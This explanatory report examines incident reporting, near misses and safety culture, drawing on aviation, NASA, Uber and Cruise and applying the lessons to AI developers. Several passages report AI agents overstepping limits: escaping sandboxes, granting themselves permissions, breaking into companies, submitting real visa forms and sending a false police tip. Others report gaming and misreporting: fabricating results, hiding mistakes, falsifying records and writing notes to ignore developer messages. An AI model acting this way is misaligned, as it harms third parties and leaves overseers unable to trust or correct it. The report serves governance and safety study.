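In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents, proposed that for each major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 events without injury. Safety managers have since drawn this ratio as a triangle, and many have inferred that reducing small accidents will also reduce deaths.

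Heinrich's ratio of near misses to serious accidents has little support. His data no longer exist, so nobody can check his figures, and the ratios reported in other fields are very different. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of about 7,700 near misses per serious accident in hospitals.

There is better evidence for a looser version of the idea. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used 13 years of records from more than 25,000 US mines. Mines with more minor incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next, and the association was stronger for more severe incidents. But the shape of the triangle depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity. The result also doesn't prove that preventing small accidents prevents deaths,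 because a badly run mine may have more of both.

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, published by the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that the rate of recorded non-fatal injuries in US workplaces fell by 51% over 15 years, while the death rate fell by only 25.5%. Researchers examined cases from seven multinational companies and judged that just 21% could realistically have killed or seriously injured someone. In a smaller sample, 42% of these dangerous cases involved a breakdown in life-saving rules, such as those for work at height, compared with none of the others. The study left out disasters that killed several people, which may have different causes.

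Near misses are best sorted by what could have happened. For example, an agent finding an open route to the internet deserves an investigation even if it happens only once. Three hundred cases of an agent saving a file in the wrong folder are poor evidence about break-ins.

### Records built from news stories

AI has no equivalent of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses. The best-known public records of AI incidents rely mainly on press reports.

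Anyone can submit a news story or other public report to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent, which sent 24 Amazon workers to hospital. Two articles about it have different headlines and emphasise different numbers, and an editor has to recognise that they describe the same event. Russo and colleagues built software that ranks the most likely matches, but a person still decides. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning reputable news outlets.

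The database accepts alleged harm and "near harm", whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. In practice, neither record can contain many near misses, because journalists seldom hear about them.

The founders of the AI Incident Database wanted developers to learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents on file in March 2025 and concluded that the database falls short of this aim, because the news stories it draws on rarely contain enough technical detail. The editors have asked developers and operators to supply their own accounts since 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. More detailed sources allow a fuller analysis. After the 2018 Uber self-driving car crash, official investigators published detailed reports, and a researcher used these and other accounts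 to identify 24 separate sources of risk.

Richards and colleagues argue that the database is more useful for studying how institutions react. Large technology companies often gave little or no formal response, even when they had both built and operated the system. Deepfakes by unknown makers led to the strongest demands for new laws. Organisations seemed to receive more substantial responses than individual victims, though the evidence was tentative. These patterns come from incidents the press chose to cover and may not hold for all incidents.

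An organisation with inside access can collect cases that never reach the press. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the companies provided their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a sandbox, giving themselves extra permissions or making up results. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each incident for how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it did to hide this, and in 25 of the 44 the agent did both.

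The forty-four cases show that the problem occurs at more than one company, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is because nobody has counted the runs in which such behaviour could have occurred. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests produced a rate of about 4 runs in 100,000, but it missed one incident.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to report incidents are new and narrow. The table compares the main ones and includes the US order on crashes of automated vehicles as a more established example.

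| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, both from January 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |
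| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A "serious incident" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | Set by member states |
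| US order on automated-driving crashes, as amended in 2025 | A crash that involves, for example, a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag or a pedestrian | 5 days; monthly for some lesser crashes | The road safety regulator, NHTSA | About $28,000 a day per violation, up to about $139 million |

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or an injury, either after someone gains access to a model's weights or after the developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

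GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet this threshold. The agents stole credentials and data, but nobody died or was injured. The deception clause comes closest to applying because agents had falsified some of their own records, but it would require showing that the falsification had made a catastrophe materially more likely. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the standard, so the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have changed anything.

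In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches can count, but its guidance is not binding.

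No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report incidents or near misses. In October 2026 a new White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. Voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA provides channels for reporting control incidents and near misses. It is the closest thing the United States has to an AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), though it is only weeks old.

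### Three clocks

A report can be late for different reasons. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes the time from an incident to its detection, the time until the company notifies those affected, and the time until the public learns of it.

Anthropic was slow to detect its incidents. In July 2026 a model it was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Models filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. The State Department processed none of them. The recurrence in August suggests that nobody had noticed the May applications,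 or at least that nobody had fixed the cause.

OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but took a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

Google was slow to tell the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an outside laboratory's tests. The news came out nearly two months after the break-ins, once *The Wall Street Journal* had asked Google for comment. OpenAI took about a week to detect the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

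Delays in discovering incidents and delays in reporting them need different remedies. Legal deadlines generally run from the moment a company discovers an incident, so they mainly shorten the time between discovery and reporting. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. Better monitoring and an easy way for outsiders to complain would both help. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

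In September 2026, OpenAI set itself deadlines for publishing safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, take longer. Employees who think the company is wrongly withholding a case can appeal to senior managers.

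OpenAI disclosed six cases at the same time:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys, failed to find the earnings figures it needed, and made them up.
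- Models uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training samples used an internal software server to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services, although their instructions allowed only local files.

Probably none of these would require a report under the California definition, but several are near misses that other developers could check for in their own systems. The oldest dates from October 2025, and the public learned of it about 11 months later. The new deadlines are a clear improvement, but they are voluntary and set no fixed limit for complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones and would have included the Australian breach.

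### Seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, made seven recommendations to lawmakers in September 2026. The right-hand column gives a case from that year for each.

| Recommendation | A case where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An OpenAI agent tried and failed to get around its internet limits on 8 May, 18 days before others succeeded |
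| Cover training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face attack came from a test, and mostly from a model never meant for release |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI decided which dates METR could study |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible |
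| Specify which data developers must keep | An Anthropic incident from January came to light only in September |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI finished its own investigation before it told Australia |
| Require plans for repairs, check that they happen, and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted its tests before it had closed every way out |

A reporting requirement needs a workable definition of an incident, because an AI company could otherwise have to report thousands of trivial events. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, offers one based on safety cases. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to argue in writing that it does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24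 hours of discovering it.

This definition does not depend on harm. If a developer claims that agents cannot reach the internet from its sandboxes, one successful escape is reportable even if the agent does nothing outside. However, developers could reduce what they must report by making vaguer claims, so somebody would have to review the argument first. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released models. It would need to include internal models to cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

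### Candour against accountability

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. Supporters want one for incident reports because a candid report may reveal what a company knew, when it knew it and which safeguards failed. Hoefer observes that these details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Without protection, lawyers will advise companies to write as little as possible. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes shielding companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and suggests legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

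Protecting incident reports could make it harder for people harmed by an agent to get compensation, because they may need the same facts. A company could also report an incident mainly to gain protection, as some pilots file reports to avoid a penalty.

The dispute is partly about whether a safe harbour protects only the report or also the conduct it describes. Under a narrow safe harbour, a court may not use the report itself, but a victim can still sue on the basis of server logs, emails and testimony. If the company instead becomes immune for whatever it reports, the victim gets nothing. ASRS is close to the narrow version, because the FAA may act on evidence from other sources, waives only the penalty, and gives no protection for accidents or crimes. A similar AI scheme could cover an agent's failed escape attempt but not a break-in at another company.

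Two features of aviation incident reporting would be hard to reproduce in AI. ASRS mostly protects individuals who fear for their licences, whereas AI companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity, which a regulator cannot protect them from so easily. Removing names also works much better for pilots than it would for AI companies. Hundreds of thousands of people could have written a given report about a missed altitude, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess which one a report describes. A scheme that took confidential reports from individual employees would be closer to ASRS.

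Cruise's case shows why protection should depend on a complete report. When its driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the federal order required a report within one day and an update within ten. Cruise sent both to NHTSA, and both left out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. At those meetings, staff did not mention it. They tried to show officials a video of the crash, but connection problems may have prevented some from seeing it.

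California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business that December.

Cruise detected the crash immediately and reported it within a day, so a safe harbour for any report filed on time would have protected the company. A better rule would accept a short first report, require the company to correct and complete it as facts emerge, and withdraw protection if the company leaves out something important that it knows. It would also help if regulators could obtain the original recordings instead of relying on a company's summary.

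### Open models have no central reporter

All these duties depend on a company being able to observe what its model does. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer receives no logs. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite an experiment from June 2026 in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals released something similar, the model's developer might learn about it from the news.

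Technical controls on a provider's platform also no longer apply when somebody runs a model at home. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products, but those ratings apply to models that large providers run for their customers.

Matias and Zhang want to extend reporting duties along the supply chain to businesses that adapt open models, build agents from them or deploy them. They would also base the rules on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, because New York's law selects models by the cost and computation of training them. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and a simple way for the public to report incidents.

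A channel for the public to report incidents would help most where nobody else has a duty or a reason to report. Victims can be the first to raise the alarm, as Hugging Face was. But a victim may see only a stolen password and strange network traffic, with no sign that an AI agent was involved. Hugging Face eventually learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI had records to search. If the attacker had run an open model on a rented server, the only records of the agent's actions might have been on that server, where the attacker could delete them.

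## Workplaces where people report problems and managers act on them

Reporting rules work only if the people closest to a problem mention it and somebody with authority then acts. Often one of these steps fails. After many accidents, investigators find that people in the organisation had known about the fault for months or years and carried on working.

### How known problems stay unaddressed

The standard example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals in its booster rockets failed that morning, and seals from earlier flights had come back damaged. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds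 later, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found from the records that managers had followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they had broken them. When a seal came back damaged, engineers studied it, concluded that they understood the problem, and judged the risk acceptable. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, a process in which a group gradually comes to see departures from its own standards as normal.

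Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings were easy to discount. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less damage or none. Others came from such unusual circumstances that engineers did not expect them to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it looked normal. Engineers also compared new damage more with the damage they had already accepted than with the original design. If each review accepted damage 20% worse than the last, no single step would look reckless, but after ten reviews the limit would be about six times the original (1.2¹⁰).

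The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. By the calculation behind the rule of three, that record is compatible with a loss rate of up to 12% per flight, even if all the flights had been in similar weather.

Schedule pressure made matters worse. NASA stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay them for a thorough analysis of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers did not correct this, because they relied on the project engineers' own analysis. The safety office got its money and authority from the organisation it was checking, and could not run its own tests.

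After the accident, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority over all its safety staff. NASA created the office, but its centres kept their own safety staff, who were funded by the activities they oversaw. In 2003 insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and engineers had come to accept that too.

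A problem can also persist because it is nobody's job to fix it. A nurse who finds a supply cupboard empty may borrow from the next ward. The patient gets treated, but the person who stocks the cupboard never hears that it was empty, and the next ward runs short.

AI developers are subject to the same processes. This may help explain why reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct flags on training environments, and why OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026.

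### More errors in better-led hospital units

Fear of blame is another reason for silence. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, measured teamwork and leadership in eight hospital units while colleagues counted medication errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper, which reports higher rates of detected errors in units whose members thought more highly of their manager and their unit, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Edmondson had expected better-led units to make fewer errors.

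Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to reveal their errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the teamwork scores nor the error counts, then observed the units and found large differences in how openly people discussed mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes managers in the open units who talked about their own mistakes. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." These differences appeared between units of the same hospital, so a hospital-wide average could hide a unit where staff are afraid to discuss mistakes.

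With only eight units, the study cannot show how much of the difference came from reporting. But staff can leave most errors unreported. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at a Boston hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported.

As with near misses, a rise in reports can be good news, because staff may be making fewer errors and reporting a larger share of them. To check, managers need a second count of errors that does not depend on willingness to report, such as one from a review of randomly chosen patient records or, at an AI developer, randomly chosen agent transcripts.

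### Evidence that speaking up prevents accidents

It is harder to show that an open climate reduces accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions. Engineering changes worked best, especially those that protect workers whether or not they choose to use them. Programmes to improve the safety climate, meaning employees' shared sense of how much priority safety really gets, had modest effects over short periods. The review found limited evidence that more intensive counselling had a strong effect, and no eligible studies of attempts to change safety culture, the deeper assumptions behind people's behaviour. Its searches ended in July 2015.

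More recent work has not settled the question. Vikan, Haugen and colleagues (2023), in *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events*, note that previous studies disagree about whether hospitals with better culture scores harm fewer patients. *Enhancing hospital safety* found a strong association between safety climate and safety performance in hospitals, but states that research has not yet established cause and effect. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* found only an indirect link between climate and accident risk, through stress.

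Edmondson found that people report fewer accidents where they are afraid, so a bad workplace can look safe in the records that researchers use. This would make the benefits of openness look smaller than they are. Still, the evidence supports only a modest effect from safety climate programmes alone. A developer would probably gain more by making technical changes in response to staff reports, such as removing an agent's access to the internet, than by running a campaign to encourage reports.

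### Separating error from recklessness

People will not report their mistakes if they expect punishment, but an organisation cannot excuse everything. A just culture protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped develop the idea, distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. The examples in the table are illustrations.

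| Behaviour | Example at an AI company | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: an unintended slip | An engineer mistypes a setting and connects a sandbox to the internet | Console the engineer and make the slip harder to repeat |
| At-risk behaviour: a shortcut that seems safe or justified | An engineer skips the check that the sandbox is sealed, because it always has been | Coach the engineer and remove the reason for the shortcut |
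| Reckless behaviour: knowingly taking an unjustified risk | An engineer knows the sandbox is open but runs a hacking test to meet a deadline | Discipline |

Managers ask a short series of questions to tell these kinds of behaviour apart. The *Just Culture Guide* (2017) is a flowchart from Los Angeles County. Its questions include whether the person knowingly violated safe procedures and whether they believed, mistakenly but in good faith, that the risk was insignificant or justifiable. The behaviour was at-risk if they held that belief and reckless if they did not. Many versions add a substitution test, which in the *Just Culture Algorithm* is whether a competent employee with equivalent training would have done the same.

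The outcome should not affect the answer, because all three engineers in the table might cause a break-in at another company, or none might. Marx says hospitals tend to blame whoever last touched a harmed patient and to overlook the same behaviour when nobody is hurt. They also hold nurses and doctors to different standards.

The categories are less clear in practice. Marx estimates that doctors on their rounds follow hand-washing rules only about half the time. This looks reckless to an outsider, but the hospital has come to accept it. When a whole group has drifted into an unsafe practice, everyone passes the substitution test, because any colleague would have done the same. That is a good reason not to punish one person, but it does not make the practice safe. At NASA, most of the people who accepted the damaged seals would have passed the test.

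Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects in *A Just Culture in Your Organization* that sorting other people's behaviour by their supposed intentions is "only apparently simple". Somebody has to decide what the engineer knew, and a manager who set the engineer's deadline has an interest in the answer. Giving the decision to a panel that includes the engineer's peers would reduce this problem but not remove it. A written policy is weak evidence of a just culture. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* reports that healthcare organisations often claim to have one when direct observation shows otherwise.

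### Blameless post-mortems

Google's reliability engineers, who keep its services running, don't assign blame when they write a post-mortem of an incident. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, they assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The engineers then have to explain why that information was wrong or incomplete.

Teams decide in advance what will trigger a post-mortem. Common triggers are lost data, an outage above a certain size, a rollback and a fault that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for a post-mortem. The team drafts an account of the incident, its effects, its causes and the planned repairs. Senior engineers check whether the analysis goes deep enough, and the team then shares the account as widely as possible.

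A chapter in Google's later workbook, also called *Postmortem Culture*, describes a real case. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers when the program that did this failed partway through. When they ran it again, it produced an empty list of machines to erase. Because of a bug, the software treated the empty list as "no filter" and, within minutes, erased the disks of every machine of that type around the world. Other data centres took over the traffic, so few users noticed, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

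The chapter includes a deliberately bad post-mortem of this incident. It blames one engineer and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". It also has four owners, so perhaps none of them feels responsible. In the good version, each repair has one owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable result, such as an alert when more than a set share of machines goes offline. Three years later, a similar incident did much less damage because of these repairs.

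Google also rewards people for finishing the repairs, since they might otherwise write excellent post-mortems without fixing the problems. One engineer released a change that brought down a critical service, rolled it back within four minutes, described the incident at a company-wide meeting, and received two bonuses from colleagues. The company is confident that post-mortems have reduced its outages, but the chapters give no figures or comparison with teams that work differently.

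A blameless post-mortem does not distinguish recklessness from other errors. An organisation can handle recklessness in a separate disciplinary process, where the engineers who write the post-mortem do not make the decisions. People will speak freely only if they believe the two processes are really kept apart.

### Stopping the line

On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team cannot solve the problem quickly. The equivalent at an AI company would be letting any engineer pause a training run or test.

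Managers tend to worry about unnecessary stops, but when accidents are expensive, most stops can be unnecessary and still worthwhile. Let c be the cost of a pause, H the cost of the incident it might prevent, and p the chance that the incident would otherwise happen. Pausing is worthwhile if

pH > c.

If a pause costs $50,000 and an incident costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile when the probability that it prevents an incident is above 0.5%. The policy would break even if 199 out of 200 pauses were unnecessary. A manager who complains after the third false alarm is in effect asking staff to wait for much more certainty than they need.

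Staff also need to be able to use their authority to stop when they are under pressure, and drills are the usual way to practise. In Google's "Wheel of Misfortune", engineers act out a past incident, and the person who led the original response helps make it realistic. An AI developer could similarly replay an old alert at night, without warning, and time how long staff take to pause the test. If they call a manager for permission first, they don't have that authority in practice.

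### High reliability against normal accidents

Safety researchers have long disagreed about how much such practices can achieve. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next. He added that their managers face contradictory demands, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

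In the 1980s a group at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which became known as high-reliability organisations. Their staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations and train constantly. They also partly resolve Perrow's contradiction by following the normal hierarchy in routine operations but letting whoever knows most about the problem decide in an emergency, whatever their rank.

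Accident records cannot easily settle the dispute, because one side can say after an accident that the organisation was not highly reliable, and the other can say after years without one that its luck will run out. Dulac, Marais and Leveson criticised both sides and pointed out that coupling is partly a design choice. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and put large distances between aircraft, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes.

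AI developers currently resemble the systems Perrow described more than those the Berkeley group studied. Agents at OpenAI cooperated in ways that surprised the company, and they can act faster than people can read their logs. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI developer's staff may have a new model every few months. However, developers can loosen the coupling much more easily than a nuclear operator can, because a paused training run does nothing, while a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Perrow's argument is therefore a stronger reason to build in pauses and isolation than to give up on managing the risk.

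### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a public road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces the death to a series of decisions about safeguards, most of which had a plausible reason.

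| Safeguard | What Uber did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Switched them off while its own system was driving | Possible radar interference |
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed it by one second, and did not use it if it could only soften a crash | False alarms, and time for the operator to take over |
| A second operator in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | A new tablet simplified the work, and Uber could run more cars |
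| Video of the operator | Rarely reviewed it | None given |

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the classification changed. The software also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, even though operators often met this hazard and another part of the company trained them for it.

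With the other safeguards gone, avoiding a crash depended on the operator paying attention. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. Volvo's standard safety systems avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations the company ran, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

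The company had good reason to expect operators to be distracted. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although it usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but it did not start checking routinely, and during the same period it removed the second operator from its cars. By then the cars had driven the route thousands of times, and by the day of the crash the total was 50,000. Each uneventful trip could make a single operator seem sufficient.

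The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in that role. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), the board's chairman calls the actions of both the car and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

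Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Marx's terms, watching a video while responsible for a moving car is almost certainly reckless. A company with a just culture could punish that behaviour and still investigate why nobody had noticed it, since replacing one operator would not have added any of the missing safeguards.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had restored the second operator and Volvo's systems, removed the braking delay, and installed cameras that trigger a chime when the driver looks away. It had also created a separate safety department. Any employee could ask for testing to be suspended, which is useful but weaker than Toyota's cord because someone else still decides whether to stop.

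### Concern channels and whistleblower laws

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers employees, interns and contractors. They can report concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line" run by the company's compliance team. The policy forbids retaliation and lets people go to regulators or Congress without telling OpenAI first.

OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For concerns about AI safety, the policy sets no such deadlines and describes the review as not "a formal investigation in nature". Compliance staff consult experts and check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the matter to senior managers or the board's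 safety committee.

This difference makes sense because many safety concerns are disagreements about uncertain risks in which nobody has done anything wrong. But the review would probably not have helped at NASA, where the proper people made the decisions and followed every procedure. A stronger process would sometimes have people outside the project run a new test.

The law gives some protection to individuals who report problems. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform directors every quarter. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in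 another team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, but many dangerous decisions about AI are legal.

The main gap in US federal protection is that existing statutes cover only people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it appears not to have become law.

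The EU's whistleblower directive covers more than current employees, including former employees, job applicants and contractors, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of that act. As OpenAI explains to its European staff in its policy, people who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

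None of these laws requires a company to act on a warning, and they cannot remove every reason for employees to stay silent. Many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer, so reporting a problem that causes a delay may cost them and their colleagues money.

### Auditing a culture

Outside assessments of AI companies have mostly examined published policies, which do not show whether people use them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades developers on safety, found that of the seven companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

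In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the whole organisation, read internal records and interview staff. The auditors would reassess slow-changing things, such as safety culture, periodically and monitor fast-changing ones continuously. Today's best practice reaches only the lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but this is not yet feasible. Until it is, auditors of safety culture have to rely heavily on what the company chooses to provide. Brundage and colleagues also warn that companies and auditors could end up meeting the formal requirements of an audit without improving safety.

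Any single measure of culture invites manipulation once managers' bonuses or a company's reputation depend on it. Some measures are harder to manipulate than others:

| Measure | How a company could distort it | A version that is harder to distort |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | Encourage trivial reports or discourage serious ones | The share of problems found by outsiders that staff had already reported |
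| Staff survey scores | Coach staff or survey only contented teams | An anonymous outside survey, with results for each team |
| Repairs completed | Mark them as finished without fixing anything | Auditors retest a random sample |
| Authority to stop work | Write it into a policy | Unannounced drills, and a check on what happened to people who stopped something |

For the first row, auditors compare their own list of problems with the staff's reports, much as a company can compare two lists to estimate how many near misses went unrecorded. A company could raise the share of problems reported by reporting everything, so auditors should also check what happened after each report. A fault that staff reported six months ago and that nobody has fixed is stronger evidence about a culture than survey answers are.

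Results for each team matter because climate varies so much within an organisation. Suppose 90% of people in 19 teams would report a serious mistake, but only 20% in the twentieth would. If the teams are equally large, the company's average is 86.5%, which looks healthy. But the twentieth team might be the one that tests whether models can hack. Auditors also need to protect people in small teams, where anonymous answers are easy to trace.

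### What competition does

Competition between developers adds to schedule pressure, although NASA's experience shows that organisations without commercial rivals can face plenty of it too. Suppose pausing a training run would cost a company $50 million, mostly in customers lost to competitors, and would prevent an expected $100 million of harm. If the company would suffer only $20 million of that harm, it would lose $30 million by pausing, even though the public would gain. Employees who know this may not bother to raise concerns about the run.

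Companies sometimes resist this pressure. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for a month, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But both companies acted once the evidence was fairly clear, as NASA did with the cracked fuel duct. It would be harder to act on an ambiguous warning shortly before a rival's launch, and outsiders would seldom learn how a company had handled one.

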